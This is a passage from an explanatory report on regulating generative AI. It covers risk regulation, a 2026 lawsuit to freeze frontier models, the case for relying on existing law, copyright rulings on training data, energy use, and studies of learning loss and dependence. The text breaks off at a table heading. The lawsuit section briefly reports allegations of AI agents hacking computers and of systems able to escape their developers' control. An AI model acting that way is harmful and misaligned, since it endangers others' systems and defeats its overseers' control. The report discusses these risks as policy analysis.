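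Policy choices can also look like technical ones. If a standard requires an image generator to block 99% of requests for sexual images of real people, an engineer can test whether the product meets it. But if users make a million such requests, 10,000 succeed. Whoever set the threshold decided that this was acceptable, and the women in those pictures had no part in the decision.

Finally, risk regulation usually does not compensate the injured. It aims to reduce risk across a population, and when a regulator fines a company, the money normally goes to the state. Kaminski also argues that the light form of risk regulation common in AI policy lacks the feedback that liability provides. Lawsuits by injured people reveal harms the regulator did not foresee and give the company a reason to prevent the next case. Other ways of making risk regulation more responsive can give the regulated industry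 too much influence over the rules.

Some kinds of risk regulation carry more of this baggage than others. Kaminski distinguishes four models:

| Model | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Quantitative risk assessment | American agencies, mainly from the 1960s to the 1980s, relied heavily on numerical estimates of risk |
| Democratic oversight | The National Environmental Policy Act, an American law, uses assessments to open decisions to public scrutiny |
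| Allocation of regulators' effort | In a British version, regulators concentrate their resources on the largest risks |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies manage their own risks, with the help of standards such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency |

The models differ in how binding they are and in who holds the company accountable. A critic who is thinking only of the last one may underestimate the others.

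Supporters of mitigation do best to treat the items on Kaminski's list as faults to correct. A legislature can pair risk rules with liability, as Congress did for cars when it left manufacturers open to lawsuits. It can also require a company to show that a use is acceptable before release, and it can state how much failure it will tolerate and why. Risk regulation can also include prohibition, since Kaminski lists precautionary bans among its tools and the AI Act contains several.

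A ban has drawbacks too. It does not compensate people already harmed unless the legislature adds a right to sue. Legislators must also weigh benefits that are as hard to measure as humiliation, such as the value of a free translation to someone who cannot read an official letter. Kaminski's most lasting point may concern the default rule. If a product can be sold unless a regulator proves it dangerous, the company benefits from any doubt. A legislature can reverse that rule for some products, such as companion chatbots for children, without reversing it for all generative AI.

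### A lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the order they seek would bar further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

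The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute about business conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based partly on the complaint, lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that is broadly as capable as people or more so;
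- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to the public's health or enjoyment of property. Swenson explains that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with these dangers. That allegation matters because a private plaintiff can sue under the statute only after losing money or property.

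The plaintiffs' evidence includes incidents in which AI agents hacked government websites and companies, and warnings from the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The plaintiffs object, much as Hartzog and colleagues do, that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products as inevitable. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

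The nonprofits and Amnesty want nearly opposite things. According to Swenson, the suit targets new models, so the chatbots already in use would apparently remain available. Amnesty would withdraw many of those chatbots but allow new ones whose developers gathered their data lawfully.

For someone worried about present harm, the suit's main weakness is that an order against five companies' future models would not remove a nudification app that runs on Stable Diffusion or bind DeepSeek. It could also keep a company from replacing a chatbot that gives dangerous advice with a new model that gives better advice. The plaintiffs can fairly answer that they are trying to prevent a catastrophe, which no later compensation could repair. That answer supports strict limits on the most advanced models, but it has little bearing on whether a country should ban the image generators and chatbots already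 harming people.

Supporters of mitigation can also point to lawsuits that seek conditions instead of a freeze. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October and want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. According to Claims Journal, an OpenAI spokesperson said after Florida's filing that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards in place. The judge had not yet ruled on Florida's request.

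## The case for relying on general law already in force

California's Unfair Competition Law, which the four nonprofits are using to try to stop new models, does not mention AI. People who would rely on existing law think general statutes like this one, and older rules on matters such as fraud and privacy, can deal with most of the harm without a ban or new AI rules. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* sets out this view at length and calls it "a defense of doing less".

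### How old law reaches a new machine

Dickinson starts from the fact that most legal wrongs depend on what one person does to another, whatever the tool. Taking someone's property by force is the same wrong with a sword as with a 3D-printed gun. Similarly, a person who publishes a false and damaging statement is liable for defamation if they were at fault, which today usually means at least careless. It has never mattered who composed the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone directory had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", and the misprint was enough for libel.

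Following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson argues that courts should hold a chatbot's maker liable if it designed the chatbot defectively, or if it learned that the chatbot was repeating a falsehood about someone and did not correct it. One possible example is ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. The argument does not show that victims are winning such cases.

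Consumer law is just as general. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any claim likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, whatever form it takes. Under negligence law, when nobody can explain why a machine failed, a court can presume carelessness if such accidents normally happen only through negligence. In 2013, a federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyotas proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a software bug.

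### The history of the elevator

Dickinson thinks legislators overlook these laws because new technology sets off a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899, a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion". Those fears were about ideas, but elevators could kill people, which makes them a better test of the argument.

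In 1854, Elisha Otis showed a New York crowd a spring-loaded brake that caught the platform he was standing on when its rope was cut. Three years later, a New York department store installed a passenger elevator, then removed it because customers refused to ride. As elevators spread, courts applied ordinary negligence law to accidents. Builders had to use adequate materials and take reasonable care, and following trade custom was not an automatic defence.

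Legislatures then added detailed statutes on rope strength, brakes and operators. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute. In 1901, Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. Dickinson concludes that fear produces cumbersome rules that soon go out of date, and suggests that the Minnesota law pleased the operators' union.

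Dickinson's own footnotes also show where general law failed, though some of these rules look foolish. In 1880, a New York plaintiff who had fallen into an elevator shaft lost a negligence claim because no evidence showed how the door came to be open. In 1895, a Wisconsin suit against an elevator manufacturer failed because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. By 1905, some statutes required automatic doors, which directly address the kind of accident in the New York case. Courts eventually dropped the contract requirement and, from the mid-twentieth century, made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but these changes came decades too late to help the Wisconsin plaintiff.

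Dickinson gives no accident figures from before and after the statutes, or any estimate of what the statutes cost. The evidence about the union is also weak, because the newspaper report that describes it as new dates from 1902, a year after Minnesota acted. Legislators did pass silly rules alongside useful ones, but this history does not show that courts would have done better alone.

### What legislators cannot know

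Dickinson's next argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the knowledge a society needs for its decisions exists only in pieces scattered among individuals. Legislators regulating self-driving cars could learn how the sensors work, but not how much risk each passenger will accept or how people in each town would trade safety against convenience. Some of this knowledge does not exist until people face the choice, so better data cannot supply it. Dickinson applies the point to political deepfakes. A law against them may protect some voters from deception but also deter a parody that would have persuaded others, and nobody can compare the two effects.

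Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge is strong against a general ban, which requires legislators to judge every use at once. It is much weaker against a rule that forbids sexual images of real people without their consent, because that rule leaves the decision to the person depicted, who knows most about it. Judges also lack this scattered knowledge, but they can adjust a doctrine when the next case comes.

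Dickinson would allow innovation until it demonstrably causes harm, a principle that the policy writer Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". By that standard, UNICEF's findings on child victims are reason enough to act on sexual deepfakes now.

### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules or officials meant to control it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company may hire lobbyists because it has billions of dollars at stake in a new law, while voters do nothing because each has only a few dollars at stake. In technical fields, officials also depend on companies to explain how the products work. Large companies can then recommend rules they already follow and smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. After Mississippi required social networks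 to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists. The law was vaguer and softer than the initiative. Dickinson grants that it still expanded users' rights and led other jurisdictions to consider similar laws. But in this case, companies weakened a rule that voters might have passed in a stronger form. Someone who dislikes that outcome could ask for a tougher legislature instead of no statute.

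AI companies have asked for some rules and resisted others. In 2025, OpenAI urged the U.S. government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body whose reviews could become a condition of selling a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum to certify companies. Either process would be harder for startups than for Google or OpenAI.

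Kreps (2024) notes in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* that company executives warned that EU AI legislation would damage Europe's competitiveness. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for government power to block models that could cause a catastrophe, but also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". A company might take both positions to burden its rivals, or because it sincerely thinks some rules are wise and others harmful.

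### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

The argument about motives resumed on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for a law on the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

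David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many businesses with small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have also long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter to remove most safeguards.

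Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies. Lawfare has noted his repeated calls to spare smaller companies.

Others distrust the companies but still want them regulated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed in September that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump foolish for denying that AI needs regulation, but objected to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

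The argument depends heavily on which companies the law would cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported an earlier quarrel over a bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill classed a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

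Sacks's concern about regulatory capture is well founded for audits and evaluators, because their cost weighs most on small companies and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The concern is weaker for the waiting period, which most slows the laboratories that would otherwise move fastest, although the delay could also protect a leader from a more reckless rival. It is weaker still for a ban on nudification tools, which does little to shield a leading laboratory from competition.

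Large companies also have advantages in court. They can outspend an injured person and settle the cases they expect to lose before a judge sets a precedent.

### Rules that become too costly to update

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations may be hard to change once adopted. Legal scholars say rulemaking has ossified when making or revising a rule takes so much time and money that agencies stop trying. An American agency that wants to issue a rule must usually invite public comment, analyse costs and benefits, satisfy reviewers elsewhere in government and draft the rule with likely lawsuits in mind. Many agencies therefore rely on informal guidance, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny. Similarly, the car safety agency NHTSA largely stopped issuing new standards and relied on recalls instead.

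Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that the computing thresholds in two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, would soon cover many more models than legislators intended. Wang and Barocas, who do not oppose AI-specific rules as such, observe that policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive AI, on assumptions that do not hold for generative AI.

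Dickinson's longest example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 against hackers who broke into government computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once office computers were common, employers and prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email at work had broken a federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, when it ruled that a police officer who had permission to use a licence-plate database did not violate the Act by searching it for personal reasons.

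This example supports Dickinson's claim that statutes stay in force after the conditions they were written for have changed. But the Act's fault was its vague and sweeping language, which is as much a danger with general wording as with narrow rules. Judges, whom Dickinson trusts to adapt the law, disagreed for decades about what the phrase meant before the Supreme Court settled the question.

Legislators can also design statutes that are easier to change. Dickinson and Frazier describe three devices:

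- A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it.
- A sunrise clause delays a law until, for example, the agency has the expertise to enforce it.
- A retrospective review checks whether the law reduced the harm.

The International Center for Law & Economics also recommends sunset clauses and periodic reviews, and would regulate only where a market has demonstrably failed. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators have the patience for such laws, but they accept narrow, temporary statutes where general law leaves a gap. Their position is close to that of Wang and colleagues, who want periodic review written into AI laws from the start. The EU's early changes to the AI Act also suggest that statutes can be revised after they pass.

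### Where old law works and where it runs out

Copyright law shows that an old statute can apply to generative AI without amendment. Kreps explains that the U.S. Copyright Act of 1976 supplies the test for whether a developer may train a model on other people's writing. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. But Dickinson and Frazier cite the same Act as one that courts have struggled to apply to works made with AI.

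Nuclear weapons are Kreps's example of a true gap in the law. No existing law settled who should control them, so in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put them under civilian control and created a commission to manage the technology. A court could have awarded damages after an accident, but it could not have set up that system. Kreps thinks older laws fit AI much better than they fit nuclear weapons.

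Sexual deepfakes may be the nearest thing to such a gap in generative AI. Dickinson's discussion of consumer law has "Deep Fakes" in its heading but covers only website designs that trick shoppers. Consumer law does little for a girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her, since she has bought nothing. Defamation requires a false statement, and a picture that everyone knows is fake may not count as one. Harassment or privacy law may help in some places. New Jersey instead set criminal penalties in 2025 for making or spreading deceptive deepfakes. Dickinson includes that law among several that legislators may have known too little to write wisely. A legislature could meet part of this concern with a new but general statute banning sexual images made or shared without consent, whatever tool produced them.

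Harm spread thinly over millions of people is harder for courts to address. Suppose a chatbot's false claims about a product cost 10 million people $3 each. The losses total $30 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups with small individual stakes fail to organise. Dickinson uses Olson's point to explain why voters lose to lobbyists, and it applies equally well to those 10 million people. A class action can combine their claims if the claims are similar enough, but that may be difficult to show when the chatbot gave each user a different answer.

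A public agency such as the FTC could sue on everyone's behalf. But Dickinson notes that the FTC has limited capacity to police online deception, and warns that ambitious officials chase headlines while neglecting "more systemic but less visible harms". When harm is spread thinly across many people, supporters of general law therefore depend on the kind of official they trust least. Other losses, such as the time readers waste on machine-written junk or the gradual decline of a skill, may not count as legal wrongs.

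Dickinson and Frazier respond to complaints about slow courts by arguing that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake. Like Kaminski, they add that lawsuits reveal unforeseen failures. But courts learn only from the cases people bring, and the $3 losses would never reach them.

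## Which harms can be separated from the technology

Supporters of harm mitigation assume that the law can remove much of the harm and leave people most of the tool. Supporters of a ban often doubt this, and each side may be right about different harms. A harm is separable from the technology if some known measure would reduce it substantially while the tool kept most of its uses. It is built in if every effective measure would also take away most of what people want the tool for. Many harms are only partly separable, because the known measures remove only some of the harm or work only on closed models.

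In the earlier model of the choice, a harm is separable if regulation can reach a high m at a low c. The test is whether this is possible, so a harm can be separable even if no company has done anything about it. Sexual deepfakes are easy to separate in a closed model, because an image generator that refuses to undress real people can still be used for other work, such as illustrating a menu. Harms from building and running the models are harder to separate.

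### Why developers want the whole web

Each time a language model in training predicts missing tokens (words or parts of words), the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. A single sentence changes the parameters very little, so the model needs an enormous number of sentences, on every subject its users might ask about.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers with a fixed computing budget did best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers now often use far more, because extra text improves small models, which are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens. English Wikipedia has about 5 billion words, so that is equivalent to more than 2,000 Wikipedias. *The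 Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes the public internet as the usual source of training text.

Schweter and Genêt (2025) explain in *The German Commons* that it is hard to establish where web text came from and infeasible to get consent from everyone who wrote it. They instead collected 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

### Training with less text, or with permission

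Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask that automated programs not collect their pages. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without pages from sites that had opted out. It found almost no difference in general knowledge as of January 2025, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and performance could suffer more if many more sites opted out.

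The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, used the same approach at a much larger scale. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they applied opt-outs retroactively, by also removing text collected before a site had blocked AI crawlers. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, so developers can respect opt-outs in a large model.

But an opt-out is much weaker than consent. The owner of a forum, not the people who post there, controls its robots.txt file. Someone's photograph or medical story may appear on a second site that has not opted out. Opt-outs therefore help publishers more than they address Amnesty International's complaint about personal data.

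A stricter approach is to train only on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources and used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. But Meta released those models in 2023, and people now expect far more from a chatbot. The experiment does not show how well the approach would work at the scale of a leading model.

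The choice of text matters as much as its legal status. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on different datasets. Two of the three permissively licensed datasets produced weaker models than the carefully selected web data did. The third, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded web dataset, on the average of 11 tests. Nearly all of its gains came from two tests that favor models trained on text resembling questions and instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. In this comparison, training on permissive data thus produced moderately weaker models.

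Developers of image models can more easily buy the training data they need, because stock agencies already hold the rights to large collections. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, mainly on its own stock library and public-domain work. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney. A developer that buys such images may indirectly use the scraped pictures that the other generators were trained on.

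Licences for text exist too. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with the money split between author and publisher. At that price, half a million books would cost $2.5 billion, which a leading AI company could afford but a university or small startup could not. Licensing also works best for owners of large collections, because a company would not find it worth negotiating with one person over a few hundred forum posts.

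### What the courts have decided about training data

American judges have so far treated training more leniently than piracy. In June 2025, a federal judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a model on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge separately considered the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a central library, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, and held that fair use did not excuse them.

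Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A judge approved the deal in July 2026, and the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits the class to owners of books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, so the settlement pays nothing to a blogger whose posts Anthropic collected from the open web.

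In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June 2025, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books, but warned that better evidence could change the result. The only appeal ruling so far went against a developer. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Ross Intelligence had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing search engine, and that the court rejected its fair use defence. Ross's product was not generative, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed this. American law on training was still unsettled in November 2026, as Williams (2026) noted in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

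A Munich court was stricter in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of well-known German song lyrics, nearly word for word, in response to simple requests. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found copying both in the model, where the lyrics were stored, and in its answers. The court held that the EU copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

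The court granted GEMA an injunction and upheld its claims for information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that OpenAI may not store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and that an appeal is pending.

In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the order covers six works and that a breach can cost €250,000. Suno must stop copying the works for training in the United States, storing them in its model and offering that model in Germany. The court applied American law to the training and decided that it was not fair use. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* explains how the court distinguished the Anthropic and Meta cases, in which users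 had not received copies of the original books, whereas Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the songs.

The Munich rulings make it harder to separate this harm from the technology with a filter. If the infringing copy is inside the model, a company that blocks the lyrics from appearing in answers still holds that copy. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated passages before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found that this made models produce memorised text ten times less often. But famous lyrics appear on the web in many slightly different forms, so some are likely to survive. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich court also directly contradicted an English court's view of what a model contains, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

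The EU's highest court may settle part of this dispute. On 3 November 2026, its adviser Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still addressed them. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), his view is that the text and data mining exception usually covers training as long as the developer had lawful access to the material, which would exclude pirate libraries. The opinion does not bind the court, but the court often follows such advice.

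Szpunar was less favourable to Google on a different practice, saying that Gemini may in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it answers questions about the news by fetching articles from the web and writing a response based on them. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) reported that a ruling against Google could force it to pay for such use. This harm is easy to separate from the tool, because Google could pay the publishers or stop fetching their articles and Gemini would still work for other tasks, such as translating a letter.

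Privacy law has done less to limit training. In May 2025, a German appeal court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In a preliminary assessment, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and noted that users could object. If someone objects after training, the company cannot delete their data as it would delete a row in a spreadsheet, because the model stores what it learned across billions of parameters. The company can block answers about that person or leave the data out of the next model.

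Only some of the harms from training data can be separated from the technology. Developers can avoid piracy by buying books. Copyright owners can be paid or have their work excluded, though this would make the models somewhat worse. But developers can't train on anything like the whole web if they need consent from every person whose data appears there, so Amnesty's complaint about consent is largely right for today's large models.

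### Energy and water

A single request uses little electricity. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) estimates that the median Gemini text request used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Someone who sent 50 such requests a day would use about 4.4 kilowatt-hours in a year, while an average American home uses more than 10,000.

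These are Google's own figures, and they exclude training, images and video. They are also medians, so they don't show how much the heaviest requests use. The water figure counts cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations consume. A report for the U.S. Department of Energy by Shehabi and colleagues (2024) estimated this indirect use at about 800 billion litres for all American data centres in 2023, when they used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 0.24 watt-hours would add about 1.1 millilitres, four times Google's figure, though the total would still be well under half a teaspoon.

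The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the global total, and projected about 945 by 2030. These figures include video streaming, online shopping and other computing, but the agency named AI as the most important driver of the growth. Amnesty International points to rising emissions at Google, which reported in 2024 that its emissions had grown 48% since 2019, and at Microsoft, whose emissions rose 29% between 2020 and 2024.

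A company can reduce the energy used per request by sending easy questions to a small model, processing many requests together, or designing a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Google said that the energy for its median request fell to one thirty-third of its earlier level within a year, mainly through such improvements. But if people then send 40 times as many requests, or ask for longer work, total consumption still rises. A company can also lower its emissions by buying cleaner electricity, even if it uses just as much energy.

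Water is easier to save. Cooling a data centre by evaporating water takes relatively little electricity, while a closed system recirculates the same water but may need more power. Microsoft said in 2024 that its new closed design would save more than 125 million litres a year at each data centre. Location also matters, because taking water from a drought-stricken valley does more harm than taking it from a wet one.

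### The votes against data centres

Averages per request do not show how a data centre affects the people who live near it. A site that drew one gigawatt all year would use as much electricity as about 830,000 American homes. Neighbours may face higher bills or polluted air while the people using the chatbot live elsewhere.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77% of voters rejected the development, and citizens had introduced more than half of the measures through initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).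 Betz (2026) reported concerns about electricity costs, local control and the pace of building in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

Local restrictions on data centres limit where companies can build, but they don't stop residents from using ChatGPT. In Ohio, for example, voters used zoning rules, challenges to rezoning and changes to city charters (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Such a rule easily passes the separability test for the town, which avoids the noise and keeps the chatbot, but nationally the harm may only move to a place with less political power. Mahoney notes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of color.

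If enough places refuse to allow new data centers, however, they will limit AI itself. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses on construction. A shortage of sites would make computing more expensive, and companies would have to ration it or build abroad. That could be a reasonable way to slow the industry's growth, but it would also affect hospitals, which use the same kind of data center as chatbots.

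### Learning less by asking more

Some harms build up gradually through ordinary use. Asking a chatbot for help with one equation does a student no real harm, but a student who asks for help with every equation may never learn algebra.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, with a chatbot that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

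| Group | Practice score compared with notes only | Exam score compared with notes only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The ordinary chatbot helped pupils finish the exercises but made them learn less. The tutoring version removed nearly all of that harm, which is good evidence that a change in design can work. But it did not make pupils better at the exam, even though they did far better on the practice exercises.

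The study covered one school and four sessions, and the exam came soon after practice, so it did not measure effects over years. It used GPT-4, which got about half of the problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but pupils might be more tempted to copy from it.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those randomly assigned to use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Some users who asked the assistant for explanations did well, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

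Both experiments measured a failure to acquire a skill. Evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and the tool was not generative.

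A harm that can be separated from the technology in an experiment may be harder to separate at home. The Turkish pupils could not switch to another chatbot during the lesson, but a pupil with a phone can switch from a tutoring chatbot to one that gives the answer. Wang and Barocas recommend that regulators consider the whole chain of risk around a use, not only the AI system. For schools, that could mean supervised exams and more written work in class, which would protect learning regardless of what software pupils have at home.

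### Dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is harder to measure. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, with OpenAI's help. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or talked, how expressive ChatGPT's voice was, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

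Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have used it more. The researchers randomised whether people used voice or text and what kind of conversations they had, and these had smaller, mixed effects. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Compared with conversations on any subject, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

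The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people dependent on average. It also lasted only a month. Its results still suggest that no simple design change, such as removing the voice or banning personal conversations, would reliably prevent dependence. A limit on daily use might do more, but the experiment did not test one.

Skill loss and dependence both come from hundreds of chatbot answers together, each of which may be accurate and kind, and from what the person did not do in the meantime, such as work through a problem or call a friend. No single answer causes the harm, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to block. Researchers can detect a difference between groups, but they usually can't tell which pupil would have passed the exam without the chatbot. In the lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths, by contrast, families can point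 to particular conversations.

Loss of work is harder to separate from the technology than some other harms. Companies often buy AI illustrations to avoid paying an illustrator, and any rule that fully protected the illustrator's job would remove that saving. Governments can retrain or compensate people who lose work, and unions can bargain over how employers use AI, but these measures distribute the loss more fairly and don't prevent most of it.

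### The harms compared

The classification below depends on current technology. Better training methods or cleaner electricity could make some harms easier to separate from generative AI, while the spread of open-weight models could make others harder to separate.

| Harm | Separable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
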